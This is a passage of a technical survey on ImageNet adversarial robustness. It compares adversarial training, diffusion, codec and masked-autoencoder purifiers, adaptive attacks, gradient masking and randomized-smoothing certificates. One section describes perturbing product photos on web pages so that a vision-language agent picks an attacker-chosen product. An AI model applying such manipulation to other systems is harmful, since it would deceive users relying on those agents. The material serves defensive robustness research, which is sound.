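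The Swin-L comes from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Adding MeanSparse raised its AutoAttack score to 62.12%. But on CIFAR-10, the gains from MeanSparse disappeared under BPDA, so the Swin-L's score without MeanSparse is more credible.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked entries on the ImageNet leaderboard as of February 2025. Seven were the Swin-L, a ConvNeXt-L trained with a similar recipe, smaller variants of these two, or models built on their weights. Because these seven are related, the leaderboard contains less independent evidence than its number of entries suggests.

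AdvXL, the method in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), uses more training data and a larger network. It does most of the training on small images with a weak attack, then finishes at higher resolution with a stronger one. Its ViT-g model has about a billion weights and trained on DataComp-1B, roughly a billion captioned images from the web. The ViT-g's robust accuracy is more than 11 points higher than the Swin-L's, and its clean accuracy is five points higher. The comparison can't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the larger network.

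Most robust networks still lose substantial clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench averaged 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.52 points below that of ordinary networks with the same architecture. The real loss is probably larger, because the ordinary networks taken from a standard software library were the versions trained with the original recipe rather than an improved one. The ten most robust models averaged 77.94% clean accuracy.

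### Clean data without attacks

AdvXL shows that adversarial training benefits from web-scale data, but not whether a network trained on that much clean data would become robust without attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the share of correctly classified images that each model got wrong after changes such as random perturbations, geometric patterns laid over the picture, natural corruptions and changes of artistic style. With $x$ training images, the average failure rate in percent followed

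$$\mathrm{ASR}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}x$$

Training on ten times as many images lowered the failure rate by about three percentage points. The formula gives a fall from 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest. This small benefit partly reflects model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues related failures to the number of weights instead, ten times as many weights was associated with a failure rate about 13 points lower. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse.

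These results provide little evidence about robustness at 4/255, because the attacks didn't use a model's gradients or limit the size of the change. A network can learn to recognize a fox through a colored grid and still fail when PGD can alter every pixel. If the formula is taken literally, reaching a 5% failure rate would also take about $10^{16}$ images, even against these easier attacks.

A test of a modern vision-language model gives more direct evidence that training on large amounts of clean data doesn't remove the weakness. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-8B, which was trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. They used 126 photographs, each with a question that the model had answered at least half right before the attack. Its accuracy fell to 22.8% under the strongest perturbation for each photograph at L-infinity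 8/255.

### DiffPure's ImageNet results

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR-10. With a WideResNet-50-2 classifier and an L-infinity limit of 4/255, they measured 71.16% clean and 44.39% robust accuracy, compared with 68.46% and 39.25% for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. They again used AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method, which was later found to overestimate DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10.

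Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with corrected gradients on 256 images. They ran 100 attack steps, averaged each gradient over 16 purifications, and purified each attacked image eight times to score it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Purifier and classifier | Clean, majority vote | Attacked, all eight right | Attacked, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02 | 12.11 | 29.69 |
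| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 77.34 | 21.09 | 32.81 |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | 75.0 | 20.70 | 32.83 |

Robust accuracy with WideResNet-50-2 was almost 15 points below the original claim, even though a majority vote favors the defense. DiffAttack, with the same gradient code, left DeiT-S with 42.21% robust accuracy under a majority vote, about nine points more than the plain attack did. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks had been equally effective against DiffPure.

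DeiT-S has essentially the same architecture as the ViT-S that Singh and colleagues trained, which allows a fairer comparison than most. Adversarial training gave ViT-S 69.2% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy. DiffPure is about eight points better on clean images and 11 points worse under attack. Adding the ConvStem narrows DiffPure's lead on clean images to about five points and widens adversarial training's lead under attack to 15. With a sample of 256 images, the margin of error is nearly six points, smaller than the gap in robustness.

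Kassis and colleagues' smooth perturbations were even more damaging. Under a majority vote, they left DiffPure with 0.00% accuracy for all three ImageNet classifiers tested, and GDMP with at most 0.39%. As on CIFAR-10, the attack limited how different the image could look rather than how much each channel value could change. Kassis and colleagues tested no adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, so these results don't show which kind of defense would resist such perturbations better.

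### Image compression as purification

A learned image codec is an autoencoder whose code must fit into a small number of bits. Its designers train it on clean images without class labels. Räber and colleagues tested several such codecs in front of a ResNet-50. Their training losses have the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}}+\lambda\mathcal{D}-\beta\mathcal{R}$$

where the rate term counts bits and the distortion $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference from the original image. The realism $\mathcal{R}$ is higher when the outputs as a group are harder to distinguish from natural images. A codec with low realism may turn a tree's leaves into a green blur, while one with high realism invents plausible leaves.

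Hyperprior, a codec trained without the realism term, is a clear case of gradient masking. At 4/255, ordinary white-box PGD left accuracy at 78.84%, about the same as on clean images, while adversarial examples made without knowledge of the codec reduced it to 48.76%. Räber and colleagues then trained a U-Net to imitate the codec and used it to compute the gradients, as in BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0.98%. In a separate test, PGD did about as well when they replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers, so the original gradients evidently contained no useful information for the attack.

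CRDR, a codec with adjustable realism, resisted attacks better. The table shows accuracy in percent on 5,000 images at 4/255 under white-box PGD.

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 |

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes the defense harder to attack. The high-realism version was also 16 points more accurate on clean images, which accounts for part of its advantage. But it kept 31% of its clean accuracy under a 400-step attack, compared with 17% for the low-realism version, so better reconstructions of clean images don't explain the whole advantage.

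Their comparison with diffusion is less convincing. They report 35.88% robust accuracy for CRDR, close to the 38.71% that Lee and Kim measured for DiffPure on ImageNet, and describe the two as comparably robust. The CRDR figure comes from ten PGD steps, and in the table, more steps reduce it by almost half. The same applies to MRIC, another high-realism codec, whose 39.00% also comes from ten steps.

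Some gradient masking probably remains in CRDR too. Räber and colleagues found that the loss around an image varied about six times as much with CRDR as with the classifier alone. At the largest budget, 16/255, attacks that used approximate gradients for the U-Net sometimes worked better than attacks that used the real ones. They also placed CRDR in front of 11 robust classifiers from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every one. Kim and colleagues and Lee and Kim had found the same on CIFAR-10 with other purifiers.

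### Masked-autoencoder purifiers

A masked autoencoder divides an image into patches, hides some of them, and learns to predict the hidden patches from the visible ones. It uses attention, which assigns each visible patch a weight for each prediction. Dou and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations disturb these weights. For a clean image, the model predicts a patch mostly from similar patches nearby, but for an adversarial image it may rely on distant, unrelated ones, which makes its predictions worse.

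AMRM-Pure uses this effect to purify the image. It repeatedly changes the pixels to reduce the reconstruction loss of the hidden patches:

$$x^{s}=\mathrm{Clip}\left(x^{s-1}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\right),\ \eta\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size and $\eta$ limits the total change. This is PGD used for defense, since it moves the image toward a lower loss instead of a higher one. Dou and colleagues applied it to a plain masked autoencoder, MAE, and to MaskDiT, which combines masking with diffusion.

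The ImageNet tests ran each purifier with a ResNet-101 on 512 images, using 200 PGD steps and averaging each gradient over 20 runs. At an L-infinity bound of 4/255, robust accuracy was 24.75% for the MAE version, 30.15% for DiffPure and 32.29% for the MaskDiT version. The MaskDiT version's two-point advantage over DiffPure is well within the margin of error, although testing both on the same images would reduce that margin.

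Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned the purifiers with the classifier's loss under L-infinity attacks, so these versions are no longer clean-only defenses. For MaskDiT, this raised robust accuracy to 36.87% and clean accuracy from 75.52% to 79.52%. Among earlier defenses with masked autoencoders, DIR trains the autoencoder and classifier together on adversarial examples, while DMAE and NIM-MAE add only Gaussian noise to the masked images.

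AMRM-Pure is hard to test because its published update uses the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Away from the clipping limit, the exact derivative of each purification step is therefore the identity, which is also what the simplest form of BPDA uses. Yet on CIFAR-10, the MAE version kept 40.53% accuracy under the exact-gradient attack and 78.89% under BPDA, a difference the formula doesn't explain. An independent test with a smooth approximation of the sign function would help show how robust the method is.

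The paper's claim to outperform adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is weak because it relies on AutoAttack, which Dou and colleagues note tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion models. Under AutoAttack, the MaskDiT version trained only on clean images has 64.97% robust accuracy, compared with 63.35% for the best adversarially trained baseline. PGD reduces the same purifier to 50.57%.

### Screens and photographs at native resolution

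Even an ImageNet classifier normally takes a photograph reduced to a few hundred pixels across. Software agents that read web pages need more detail, because shrinking a page can make its text illegible. Lin and colleagues tested purifiers on inputs to such agents, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels. The test covers higher resolution but not a large number of classes, since the agent only had to answer a question about a photograph or choose one of five products on a page.

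The main purifier was Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds more noise where the vision model's attention is strongest. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking each photograph to the image size the diffusion model was trained on lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points when predictions were combined over 20 runs. On the web pages, which were 960 by 540 pixels, shrinking lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points and tiling lowered it by 3.0. A diffusion purifier can therefore work on images larger than those it was trained on if it processes them in pieces.

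Lin and colleagues then attacked one product photograph on each page to try to make the agent choose that product. The budget was 64/255, large enough for the changes to be visible. The table shows the agent's accuracy in percent on 60 pages when the attacker did not know about the defense and when the attacker optimized the attack through it.

| Defense | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
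| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| DC, four denoising steps | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC with more noise outside the attention mask | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Diffusion with one noise level everywhere | 85.0 | 50.8 |

The three diffusion purifiers perform almost equally well against the unaware attacker, but differ by up to 30 points under the adaptive attack. Even the adaptive attack was fairly weak, with 60 steps and an average of only two noise draws per step, compared with 20 in the stronger tests of DiffPure. Lin and colleagues describe its results as upper bounds. The attack also had to produce one particular wrong choice, which is harder than producing any mistake.

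Setting the noise level separately for each image did not help. SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each input needs, kept 56.7% accuracy against the unaware attacker, while a fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the photograph contained a smooth perturbation, apparently because such a perturbation looks like normal image content. The manifold argument implies that this would also make the perturbation hard for an autoencoder to remove.

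### The empirical results together

The table lists the main tests of defenses trained only on clean images, with the adversarially trained Swin-L in the last row for comparison. Accuracies are in percent. "Exact" gradients are computed through the whole defense.

| Defense and classifier | Source | L-infinity budget | Attack | Gradients | Images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
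| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | Nie and colleagues | 4/255 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 512 | 71.16 | 44.39 |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2, majority of 8 | Kassis and colleagues | 4/255 | AutoAttack, 100 steps | Exact | 256 | 77.02 | 29.69 |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S, majority of 8 | Kassis and colleagues | 4/255 | AutoAttack, 100 steps | Exact | 256 | 77.34 | 32.81 |
| DiffPure, ResNet-101 | Dou and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD, 200 steps | Exact | 512 | 77.51 | 30.15 |
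| AMRM-Pure with MAE, ResNet-101 | Dou and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD, 200 steps | Described as exact | 512 | 67.53 | 24.75 |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, ResNet-101 | Dou and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD, 200 steps | Described as exact | 512 | 75.52 | 32.29 |
| Hyperprior codec, ResNet-50 | Räber and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD, 10 steps | U-Net stand-in | 50,000 | 78.73 | 0.98 |
| MRIC codec, high realism, ResNet-50 | Räber and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD, 10 steps | Exact | 50,000 | 63.06 | 39.00 |
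| CRDR codec, high realism, ResNet-50 | Räber and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD, 400 steps | Exact | 5,000 | 62.02 | 19.22 |
| DC on web pages, Qwen3-VL-8B | Lin and colleagues | 64/255 | Adaptive, 60 steps | Through the denoiser | 60 | 90.0 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial training, Swin-L | RobustBench | 4/255 | AutoAttack | Exact | 5,000 | 78.92 | 59.56 |

The three tests by Dou and colleagues are directly comparable because they used the same classifier and attack settings. The two tests by Kassis and colleagues used the same attack settings but different classifiers. The DiffPure results from the two groups are roughly comparable. The groups used different classifiers and scoring methods, but both found about 30% robust accuracy.

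Among the codecs, CRDR's 19.22% is a better estimate than MRIC's 39.00%, because only CRDR was attacked with more than ten steps. The web-page result cannot be compared with any other row. The Swin-L is larger than the classifiers used with the purifiers, so its lead of nearly 30 points over DiffPure overstates the benefit of adversarial training. The 11-point difference for DeiT-S and ViT-S is a fairer estimate of that benefit for small networks.

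### Provable robustness from a clean-trained denoiser

All the robust accuracies above could fall if someone finds a better attack. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the answer. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each one, and takes the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability at least $p_A$ and any other with probability at most $p_B$, the result is certain not to change within a radius of

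$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Testers usually take $p_B=1-p_A$, the worst case, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The formula comes from the least favorable classifier with a given $p_A$, whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the perturbation $\delta$. Moving the image toward this boundary lowers the probability of the right answer to

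$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The correct class keeps its majority as long as this probability stays above one half, which holds when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<R$. No other classifier with the same $p_A$ can do worse.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and enough noisy copies get the label "cat" to establish that $p_A$ is at least 0.90. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)\approx 1.28$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. A perturbation of L2 size 0.5 could lower the probability of "cat" to 0.61 at worst, so "cat" would still be the most common label. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically 0.1%, because the defender estimates $p_A$ from a sample.

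Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) therefore puts a denoising autoencoder in front of an existing classifier and applies randomized smoothing to the combination. The autoencoder only has to remove random noise. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether it can also remove adversarial perturbations, which is the main question about purifiers. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the method certified the correct label for 33% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5.

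Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and a much stronger classifier. On the diffusion model's scale of $-1$ to 1, the noise has standard deviation $2\sigma$. They therefore choose the noise level at which

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}=2\sigma,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{1}{1+4\sigma^2}$$

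For $\sigma=0.5$, this gives $\alpha_t=0.5$. The method multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, removes the noise in one step instead of running the whole reverse process, and classifies the result. Neither network needs adversarial examples or retraining for this purpose.

The main competing approach adds adversarial training. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman and colleagues (2019) generated attacks against the smoothed classifier and trained on the attacked images with noise added. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which each method proves that the correct answer can't change within the radius.

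| Method | Trained on adversarial examples | Certified at L2 0.5 (%) | Certified at L2 3.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | No | 33 | not given |
| Adversarially trained smoothing (2019) | Yes | 56 | 20 |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | No | 71 | 13 |

At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion denoiser's certified accuracy is 15 points higher than the adversarially trained network's. This is the strongest ImageNet result for clean-only training, and no future attack can reduce it. But the classifier behind the denoiser is a large transformer pretrained on extra data, while the adversarially trained network is a ResNet-50. The 2020 method used the same architecture as the adversarially trained network, and its certified accuracy was 23 points lower than that network's. The clean-only approach has the advantage of being able to use the best available classifier without retraining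 it.

The diffusion denoiser loses its lead at larger radii. Certifying a radius of 3 requires enough noise to hide image details that no denoiser can restore. At that radius, adversarial training has a certified accuracy seven points higher, despite using a weaker classifier.

### From an L2 certificate to an L-infinity budget

A certified radius of 0.5 proves little about L-infinity 4/255 on ImageNet. If the attacker changes all $d$ channel values by $\epsilon$, the perturbation has an L2 size of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. For a 224 by 224 image,

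$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.09$$

This is about 12 times the certified radius. A radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against L-infinity changes of up to 0.33/255, a third of one brightness level. Even a radius of 3 covers only about 2/255.

More computation doesn't easily close the gap. If the defender uses $\sigma=1$ and classifies 10,000 noisy copies, all correctly, then $p_A$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.2. A radius of 6.09 would need about 12 billion copies without a mistake. Kassis and colleagues left certified defenses out of their tests partly because even the thousands of copies used in practice take so much computation.

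Larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighboring pixels contain similar information and a classifier can average over them. In principle, the defender could increase $\sigma$ along with the resolution, and the certified radius might grow as fast as the L2 size of the attack. The published ImageNet certificates mostly use values of $\sigma$ between 0.25 and 1, the same as for CIFAR-10. A change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 size of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, while a change of 4/255 to every value has an L2 size of almost 20 on a web page of 960 by 540 pixels.

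An attack at 4/255 may still fail without the guarantee. The certificate has to cover the worst direction for the least favorable classifier, and a real network may resist much larger perturbations. Measuring the network's actual robustness requires adaptive attacks on the smoothed system.
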